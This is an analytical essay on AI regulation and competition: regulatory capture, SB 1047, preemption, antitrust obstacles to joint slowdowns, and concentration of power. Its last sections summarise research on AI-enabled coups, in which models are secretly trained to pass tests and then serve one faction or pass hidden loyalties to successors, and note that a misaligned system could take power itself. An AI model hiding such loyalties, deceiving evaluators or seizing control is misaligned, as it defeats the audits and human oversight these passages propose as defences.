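On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. OpenAI was then the clear leader, and critics saw an attempt to make competitors get permission before they could catch up. Six days later Altman and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be allowed to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. The exemption would have spared most startups, but not the few rivals able to challenge OpenAI at the frontier.

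Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying in the other direction in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had urged the European Union to weaken its AI Act and had argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. Both campaigns would make sense for a company that wanted a barrier against future rivals and few duties for its present products, or for one that believed the danger lay in future models, which is what Altman told the senators.

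His later conduct does not fit the exclusion theory well. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous for the American lead. OpenAI had much stronger competitors by then, so a licence requirement would have been more useful for keeping rivals out than in 2023. In July 2026 he changed course again and proposed an American-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through such a process, while startups would find it much harder.

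Congress never created the licensing agency, so the 2023 proposal cannot be a case of completed capture. It was lobbying for a rule that might have helped OpenAI, and the evidence of intent is ambiguous. Lawmakers are still proposing the idea, despite Altman's changes of mind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before companies release advanced models, and describes it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

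### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

Most of the leading firms opposed the bill, though it gave them a good opportunity if they wanted regulation as a barrier against newcomers, because few newcomers could spend $100 million on one model. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also objected, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, which said the bill would harm startups and open-source developers. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees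 of leading AI companies supported it.

Anthropic first asked the legislature to drop a planned new state agency from the bill and to rely on penalties after a disaster instead of enforcement beforehand. Legislators removed the agency and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic had therefore made the bill less demanding for the largest companies, including itself. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to overburden competitors with rules, and fits somewhat better with an attempt to weaken regulation.

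Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting.

SB 1047 is the strongest of these cases for weakening capture, but the proof is incomplete. There is good evidence that most leading firms intended to stop the bill, and some evidence that they succeeded. The industry opposed it loudly, and earlier in the month he vetoed it, Newsom worried publicly about a chilling effect on open-source developers, which was one of the industry's arguments. But members of Congress and academic researchers also urged him to reject the bill, and a law that met his written objections might have covered more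 companies. To call the veto capture, one must also show that the bill would have served the public, which experts disputed.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

"Regulatory capture" became a slogan in this dispute after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in October 2025. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the essay argued too many people were pretending that AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Vice President JD Vance had already suggested that AI companies asking for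 regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* links his remark to a view then common in the administration, that people greatly exaggerated what AI could do.

Clark called the criticism "perplexing". The Decoder traced the quarrel to Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's disclosure law. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported that a week later Amodei listed the company's points of agreement with the administration, including its federal contracts and its support for Trump's AI action plan. He also answered the criticism directly, writing that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

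That exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 crushes startups, since the law's main duties do not apply to them. It does less to answer the broader suspicion of regulatory capture, because a company can support a mild law while hoping for stricter ones. Sacks's claim about causation was the weakest part of his argument, because every American state considered AI bills in 2025, many on matters such as deepfakes that had little to do with Anthropic.

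Sacks himself then weakened the claim about intent. In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell advanced chips. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group sympathetic to him, reported that he thought the motive might be ideological rather than a wish to exclude competitors. If so, Anthropic is acting as a Baptist. Its preferred rules might still be bad, but because of a mistaken belief about danger, which Sacks would need to argue against directly.

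David Sacks has tried to show that major AI companies intend regulatory capture. In September 2026 he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off new calls for reform. Other evidence of intent has been second-hand. On Sacks's podcast in August, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks called this hubristic and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

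Sacks made the charge again after Amodei's second essay, this time with an economic argument. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), quotes him describing the costs of Amodei's plan as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He says the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

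Fixed costs favour large firms. If testing costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends 20%. But this disadvantages only the small companies that the rules cover. Amodei addressed his proposals to frontier companies, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). A business that adapts a small model would normally fall outside them. VandeHei and Allen reply to Sacks that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. But a law that covered those models would impose the costs Sacks describes.

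Sacks would rather discipline the companies through product liability than through an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). His December argument is a reasonable warning about how to draft a law. It would support a charge of capture only if Anthropic were trying to extend the costly duties to small rivals, which the plan he was criticising does not do.

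### Preemption and the political committees

A preemptive federal law stops states from making or keeping their own rules on the same matter. Companies make the legitimate argument that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would hurt small firms most. Preemption becomes a means of capture that weakens regulation when the federal rule protects people less than the state laws it removes. The extreme case is a federal law that blocks state rules and puts nothing in their place. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that came close to this, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

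Amodei opposed the moratorium in 2025, yet the draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 would itself have preempted state law. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company had turned its published policy ideas into legislative language and shared it with a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have removed. Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put a company with a reputation for safety on the defensive.

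The draft gives stronger grounds for suspicion than SB 53 does. Anthropic wrote the draft, and its preemption clause would have freed the company from some state duties. But Anthropic has not obtained the clause. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 preempts stronger state laws.

The leading firms and their investors are also spending money on opposite sides. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours a single national framework over state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes preempting state rules without a strong federal standard. Public First planned to raise $50 million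 to $75 million. Meta had set aside about $65 million for its own committees, mainly for state elections. These figures predate most of the campaign for the November 2026 midterms and cover money raised or promised rather than spent. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed midterm spending.

Large donations are good evidence of intent, and the committees publish their aims. The donations are weaker evidence of capture, because donors can spend heavily and still lose. They also pose a problem for Stigler's theory, which works best when an industry wants one thing. Frontier AI companies agree on some matters, such as the danger of open-weight models, but are fighting over others. One faction could still capture a regulator, but it would first have to defeat its competitors.

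### Does a firm's gain disprove the danger?

A firm can gain from alarm about a real danger, but much of the argument about capture infers from the gain that the danger is invented. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. Even if that is entirely correct, it gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate the danger but does not change what the models can do.

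Probability makes clear how much a motive should matter. What counts is how much more likely the firm would be to warn if the danger were real than if it were not:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not).

Someone might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. If a self-interested firm would warn with probability 90% when the danger is real and 60% when it is not, its warning raises that estimate only to 27%. If an expert with nothing to gain would warn with probability 90% and 10% respectively, the expert's warning raises the same 20% estimate to 69%. If the firm is equally likely to warn in either case, its warning leaves the estimate at 20%. These numbers are invented, but the result is general. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning is evidence of safety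 only if the firm is more likely to warn when there is no danger.

In 1986 the chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. DuPont was working on substitutes, and some European officials suspected it of seeking a commercial advantage. They may have been right, but measurements of the atmosphere showed that the gases were destroying ozone, whatever DuPont's motives were.

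For AI, the equivalent is evidence that does not depend on a company's word, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. If a financial interest refuted a claim, it would also refute Sacks's claim that the danger is overblown. He made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out.

### Does a real danger vindicate the firm's rule?

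A serious risk justifies some rule, but it leaves many choices open, and an AI firm will naturally prefer the options that suit it. Accepting the danger therefore does not mean that the firm's proposed rule is right. Mowshowitz fears AI far more than most people do and still found Anthropic's draft bill unacceptable. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively and hold the industry liable for harm, a remedy he credits to Lina Khan, the commission's former chair.

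Karpf overstates his case when he says "all." A government power to block training and internal use would cost Anthropic money whenever it was used, and the company would have to show evaluators and regulators things it would rather keep private. He is right that Amodei wants the government to require practices Anthropic has already adopted, such as embedded evaluators. A company that has already paid for a precaution gains when its rivals must pay too. But the same is true of any company that takes a sensible precaution early, so this advantage alone doesn't show whether a rule is captured or good.

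A company's positions on the choices that the danger leaves open reveal more about its intent. These choices include how much harm a law requires before a company must report an incident, who chooses the evaluators, which state laws survive and who pays for damage. Anthropic's October draft included a high threshold for catastrophe and broad preemption of state laws, which both favoured the company, though it did not ask for immunity from lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the December bills according to Hashim and colleagues, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Both provisions address the danger that Anthropic describes, but would leave the company with less control than its own draft did. How Anthropic lobbies on them will be better evidence of its intent than anything in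 Amodei's essays.

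## Whether a slowdown shields leading firms from competition

A rule entrenches the leading firms if it protects them from competitors, even if none of them asked for it and whatever its drafters intended. Evidence about motives therefore cannot settle whether a rule has this effect. Häggström, who wants frontier development to stop and has no AI company to protect, could draft a slowdown that entrenched Anthropic. A slowdown that Anthropic drafted in its own interest could end up helping a competitor.

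The argument that a slowdown would entrench the leaders, to the public's cost, has three premises:

1. The rule holds back followers, or raises their costs, more than it does the leaders'.
2. Without the rule, the followers would catch up.
3. The public loses if they do not.

The critics in Allyn's NPR story of 23 September 2026, who fear for smaller firms trying to catch up, rely mainly on the first two. The Trump administration made the same charge more bluntly. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, and the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away.

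Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned with the third premise. In Konwinski (2026), *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he recalls that Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without telling users and reversed course after researchers complained. He was troubled less by the decision than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to make that decision. He accepts that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system".

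### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that cuts its prices to drive out competitors has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. If it raises its competitors' costs instead, they have to charge more or sell less, and the firm gains at once, without any of them going bankrupt. It can gain even if its own costs rise, provided that the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does.

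Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to the leader's cost of processing a million words and $3 to each smaller competitor's. If the smaller competitors' costs set the market price, the price rises by $3, and the leader earns $2 more on every million words it still sells. Customers then pay for both the tests and the leader's extra profit.

In a well-known example from American coal mining, small companies accused large ones of agreeing with the miners' union to impose a high wage on the whole industry. The large companies used more machinery, so wages made up less of their costs and a uniform increase hurt them less.

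The theory applies to some AI rules better than others. A cost that grows with each use of a model would push up prices much as the coal wage did. A fixed annual cost, such as an audit, does not raise the cost of serving another customer, so it helps the leader only if some competitors give up or never start. A speed limit may even save firms money, because they train fewer models. Whether it helps the leader depends on how it changes the gap between the leader and its competitors.

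### Website vendors after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Its effects on competition are easier to measure than those of most rules, because outsiders can see which suppliers a website uses. When someone opens a page, the browser also contacts the companies that supply the page's advertisements, visitor statistics and videos.

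Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used this to follow more than 27,000 websites through 2018. They chose the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and visited them repeatedly while appearing to be a user in France. They first recorded over 375,000 links between sites and vendors. One week after enforcement began, links had fallen by 15%, with three-quarters of that drop coming within two days of the deadline. Concentration among vendors, which rises as the largest ones gain market share, had increased by 17%. Websites had dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms.

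By the end of the year, both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels, but the figures for advertising, the category regulators had examined most closely, had not. Sites' use of advertising vendors fell by 24% in the first week and was still down 6% in December, while concentration rose by 25.3% and was still up 6.3%.

It is unclear why the effect faded. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the law. The use of vendors had also been growing for years, which may have hidden a lasting loss. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because the law also covered foreign sites with European visitors. They also did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether anyone paid more. Their finding about concentration is fairly secure, though, because Peukert and colleagues reached the same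 result with data collected from the United States.

The concentration came about because websites chose which vendors to keep, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have kept large ones partly to limit their own legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might pick a company whose models have passed an official audit for the same reason. An exemption for small developers would not prevent this, because it would spare them the cost of the audit but leave them without a certificate to show the hospital.

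The effect is unlikely to be the same size under frontier AI rules, because the GDPR applied to vendors of every size, whereas most frontier rules cover only a few of the largest developers. The GDPR also made customers nervous about their suppliers. A limit on how fast Anthropic may improve Claude gives a hospital no reason to avoid a smaller developer, so the study is evidence about audits and liability much more than about limits on the pace of development.

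### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, about the same gap as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months.

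Other measurements suggest a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the private tests probably better indicate how models handle unfamiliar work.

Over a longer period, the followers have done fairly well. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after its release. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after that model's release.

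But a follower that stays four months behind year after year keeps pace without catching up. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert argues that whether open models keep up in the long run depends more on economics than on ability. Closed labs may also be able to train their models directly on user feedback, which a developer that only publishes its model's parameters does not receive.

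The second premise is therefore weaker than the critics suggest. Followers reach the leaders' old level within months, which benefits customers, but these figures don't show that followers are about to overtake the leaders. The figures also leave out followers with closed models, such as Musk's xAI, which may be closer to the frontier or further away.

### A follower eight months behind

Whether a slowdown shields the leading firm can depend on the type of slowdown, as an invented example shows. A follower is eight months behind the leader, roughly the gap on private tests. One unit of capability is what either firm achieves in a month at full speed, so the leader starts at 8 and the follower at 0.

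If the law holds only the leader to half speed, then after t months the leader has reached 8 + t/2 and the follower t. They draw level when

8 + t/2 = t,

which gives t = 16 months. If the law holds both firms to half speed, the leader stays 8 units ahead, but the follower now takes 16 months to cover that distance instead of 8.

A ceiling works differently. Suppose nobody may go beyond 12 units. The leader reaches that level in 4 months and has to stop, and the follower catches up 8 months later. But if the ceiling is 4 units, which the leader has already passed, the leader keeps its present model and the follower can never build one as good.

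| Rule | Leader after 16 months | Follower after 16 months | How long the follower trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 16 | 8 months |
| Leader alone at half speed | 16 | 16 | Level |
| Both at half speed | 16 | 8 | 16 months |
| Ceiling at 12 units | 12 | 12 | Level |
| Ceiling at 4 units, existing models exempt | 8 | 4 | For as long as the ceiling lasts |

When both firms run at half speed, the delay doubles, but the leader's model is no further ahead on any given day than it would have been without the rule. The harm to competition is therefore smaller than the doubled delay suggests. Still, each advantage lasts twice as long and the leader has to pay for only half as many new models to keep it, which a firm could well find more profitable than racing.

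Followers learn from leaders, as the AI Futures Project pointed out about China, so a slowdown by the leader alone could slow them too. If it cut a follower to three-quarters of its normal speed, the gap would close in 32 months instead of 16.

Actual proposals fall in different rows of the table. The 2023 letter would have stopped only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI's competitors could have used the six months to approach GPT-4's level. The MIRI draft treaty comes closest to the last row, since it would ban training at the scale of some existing models but allow continued use of them. It would entrench the owners of today's best closed models more firmly than any other proposal, although its drafters have no stake in any of those models.

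The waiting period could narrow the gap between leading firms and followers or make it last longer, depending on which models it covers. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a follower can keep going until it reaches the frontier. Amodei's proposed law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, and legislators could specify in one sentence whose earlier models count. If earlier models from any company count, the rule slows only the leaders and the gap narrows. If only the same company's earlier models count, followers also have to wait and the gap lasts longer.

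Amodei has given the critics some reason for suspicion. In his September essay he wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Leading firms can keep their advantage during a slowdown only if their followers slow down too. They would accept such a rule more readily than one that let others catch up, so it would be easier to pass, but it would also be more likely to entrench them.

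### A fixed cost of $50 million a year

The fixed costs that Sacks warned about can also make followers fall further behind. Suppose audits, reports and safety staff cost every developer $50 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| $500 million | 10% | Nothing, until revenue grows any further |
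| $100 million | 50% | Nothing |

A revenue threshold like those in the state laws protects startups only until they grow large enough to threaten the leading firms. A mid-sized firm whose revenue grows from $500 million to $501 million takes on a duty that costs $50 million in return for $1 million of sales. To avoid this, it might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger company.

Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows. They could also have a government agency do the testing and charge developers in proportion to their revenue. A levy that took $50 million from the largest firm would take about $370,000 from the middle one and $74,000 from the smallest. But a developer would still have to pay its own safety staff.

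A $50 million cost is a small obstacle for a company that intends to compete at the frontier. Even for a newcomer with only $2 billion to spend on chips, it would add just 2.5% to its chip spending in the first year. A revenue threshold can also exempt too much, because a laboratory with billions in funding but nothing yet on sale would avoid the main duties while training a model as dangerous as any of the leaders'.

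### What the public gains from followers

A follower's model can benefit even customers who never use it. Many startups build their products on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also sell applications of their own. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, warn that these providers can use prices, speed or quality of service to hold back the startups that depend on them, and propose forbidding such discrimination. Without such a rule, a startup's best protection is the threat to switch suppliers, which works only if another supplier is nearly as good.

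Followers also make AI cheaper. Interconnects reports very large cost reductions once an open model can do a given task. In the worked example, holding both firms to half speed would mean the public pays the leader's price for a new task for 16 months instead of 8. The public would also wait longer before AI could do the task at all.

But competition between AI companies also does harm. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites earlier work by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that describes the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which every developer would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it gains by defecting. For people who fear that race, reducing some competition is the purpose of a slowdown. They can still want firms to compete on the price and reliability of existing models, and a speed limit on new capabilities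 doesn't restrict that competition. The third premise is therefore strong for rules that drive cheap suppliers out of the market and much weaker for rules that only slow the race for new capabilities.

An industry can thrive under safety regulation and still have very few firms in it. Boeing and Airbus, for example, make most of the world's large airliners. Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it does not answer the charge that regulation entrenches leading firms.

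### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

According to Axios, the employees who petitioned Washington in July acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The labs could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but American antitrust law may forbid it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might find it illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

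Even a court that applied the rule of reason might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some chance that judges would be more lenient with AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with them. But few company lawyers would want to test this, because a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

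The legal risk depends on how the labs organise the pause. Felstead compares three versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. A formal agreement among the labs carries the most risk. Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

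Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back. Firms in a cartel face the same problem as labs in a safety race, since all of them gain if everyone holds back but each is tempted not to. A court that sees competitors restricting output and policing one another cannot tell from this conduct whether they fear a catastrophe or want higher profits.

In September 2026, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies behind them, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they allege the companies agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying customers. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement existed. Altman, Musk and Hassabis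 all publicly backed Amodei's September proposal, but American courts do not treat similar statements or conduct as proof of a conspiracy without further evidence.

### Lawful ways to slow down

A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but it then risks losing its place to a less cautious competitor.

Federal agencies could reduce the legal risk AI labs face in acting together by saying which arrangements they would tolerate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration among competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect the labs' safety work. Felstead wants the new guidelines to describe when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure the labs about federal enforcement, but it would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.

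Congress could go further and grant an antitrust exemption. A 1984 law already gives milder antitrust treatment to companies that do research together, though it would hardly fit an agreement to do less research. The broad exemption the AI companies asked for has little support outside the industry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Felstead, who is far more sympathetic to a pause, also opposes a broad exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. An exemption could, for instance, cover only halts that an outside examiner triggers, expire after a few months, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers.

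The cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to slow down or stop under stated conditions. Companies that obey a binding legal duty are not conspiring, so they need no antitrust exemption. They may also lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law, even if they are meant to eliminate competition. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown that they could not agree on by themselves without antitrust risk.

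Lina Khan, the former chair of the FTC, argues that the government can act against reckless racing without a new statute. According to *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), she points to a 1934 Supreme Court decision against conduct that sets off a race to the bottom. The ruling that fits this description, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, concerned a company that sold sweets to children in packages that worked like a lottery. The court let the FTC stop the practice, in part because competitors had to copy it or lose business. By analogy, the agency might order each AI company separately to stop cutting corners on safety, without the companies having to agree on anything. It is uncertain whether judges would extend that ruling to the training of frontier models.

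Khan does not trust the current government to use this power. The FTC confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies in the autumn, but she advised people to take it "with a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair has said that President Trump decides what it does. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she also rejected the White House accord, recalling that social media companies had made similar promises a decade earlier. She called on Congress to legislate as it had for railways, medicines and nuclear power. Legislation would remove the antitrust risk, since Congress may lawfully require leading firms and their competitors to slow down by the same proportion, but it might still protect the leaders.

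## Concentration of power beyond the market

Concentration of power means that very few people, who may run a company, a government or both, gain control over political, military or economic decisions. A law that protects Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from competitors doesn't go that far, because it brings them customers and profits but no military force or votes in Congress. Supporters of a halt think racing to develop AI leads to concentrated power, while their opponents think enforcing a halt does.

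### Market share and command

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, yet it has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government would not grant an export licence. Conversely, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no customers or market share, but it gave the American government a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons.

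Frontier AI could concentrate political power even in a competitive market. For example, five firms might have equal market shares while one of them lends an unreleased model to a president who wants to stay in office illegally. Competition law would do little to prevent that.

Market reach can still turn into political influence. Axios reported that, in a January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He said some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people and could use their products to "brainwash" them. A company with few users could not do this, even with a very good model.

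### Coups without accomplices

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not carried out the order. Within three hours of the declaration, lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

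Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Anyone who seizes a state by force needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians.
2. These people can refuse, which defeats some coups and deters others.
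3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do their work.
4. A few people may control those systems.

If all four hold, a very small group, or perhaps one person, could take over even an established democracy. Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would raise the risk.

One risk is that a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Soldiers may feel bound by a constitution or be reluctant to shoot their neighbours, but AI systems have no such restraint unless somebody builds it in. The proposed remedies are to require that government AI obey the law and not help with a coup, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers so that no one supplier's systems could act unopposed.

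Secret loyalties are harder to detect. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests and later secretly serve a particular person or group. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every inspection and then take part in a coup. If models do most of the work of building their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on to them. The three researchers want auditors to search models for hidden loyalties.

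The last danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have sole access to a model far better than any other at hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design, and could use it to gain power for months before attempting a coup. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers share their best systems with several other bodies and that governments have more oversight of frontier projects. A legislature with access to the same model could use it to check the executive's actions. But wider sharing also gives thieves and terrorists more chances to obtain the model, a drawback the other remedies don't have.

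The third step is the weakest today. In December 2026 AI writes most of the leading firms' code, but armies still need soldiers. Exclusive access is the most immediate of the three dangers, because hacking and persuasion don't require robots. The argument also assumes that the systems would obey the plotters. A commenter on the paper's page on the forum LessWrong points out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use humans to keep it in check, which would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. That risk should deter careful plotters, but it would make reckless ones more dangerous to everyone.

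### Losing influence with no coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through current trends and incentives, without anyone planning it and without hostile AI or a sudden jump in capability.

The argument is that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work more cheaply, each company has reason to replace its staff, and a government that taxes AI firms has less reason to care what its citizens earn or want. These changes reinforce one another, because people with little economic power find it harder to obtain laws that protect what they have left.

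States that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Political scientists have found that these states tend to be less democratic, and one explanation is that their rulers depend less on taxpayers. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived. Its example suggests that people can avoid the outcome if they act early, but it does not show that institutions could survive a change that also made workers and soldiers unnecessary.

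*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control, or gradual disempowerment, as unintentional and caused by many agents. A coup is deliberate and has identifiable leaders, so investigators can look for it and courts can punish it, but with gradual disempowerment there may be no one to arrest. The paper therefore places much of the remedy downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

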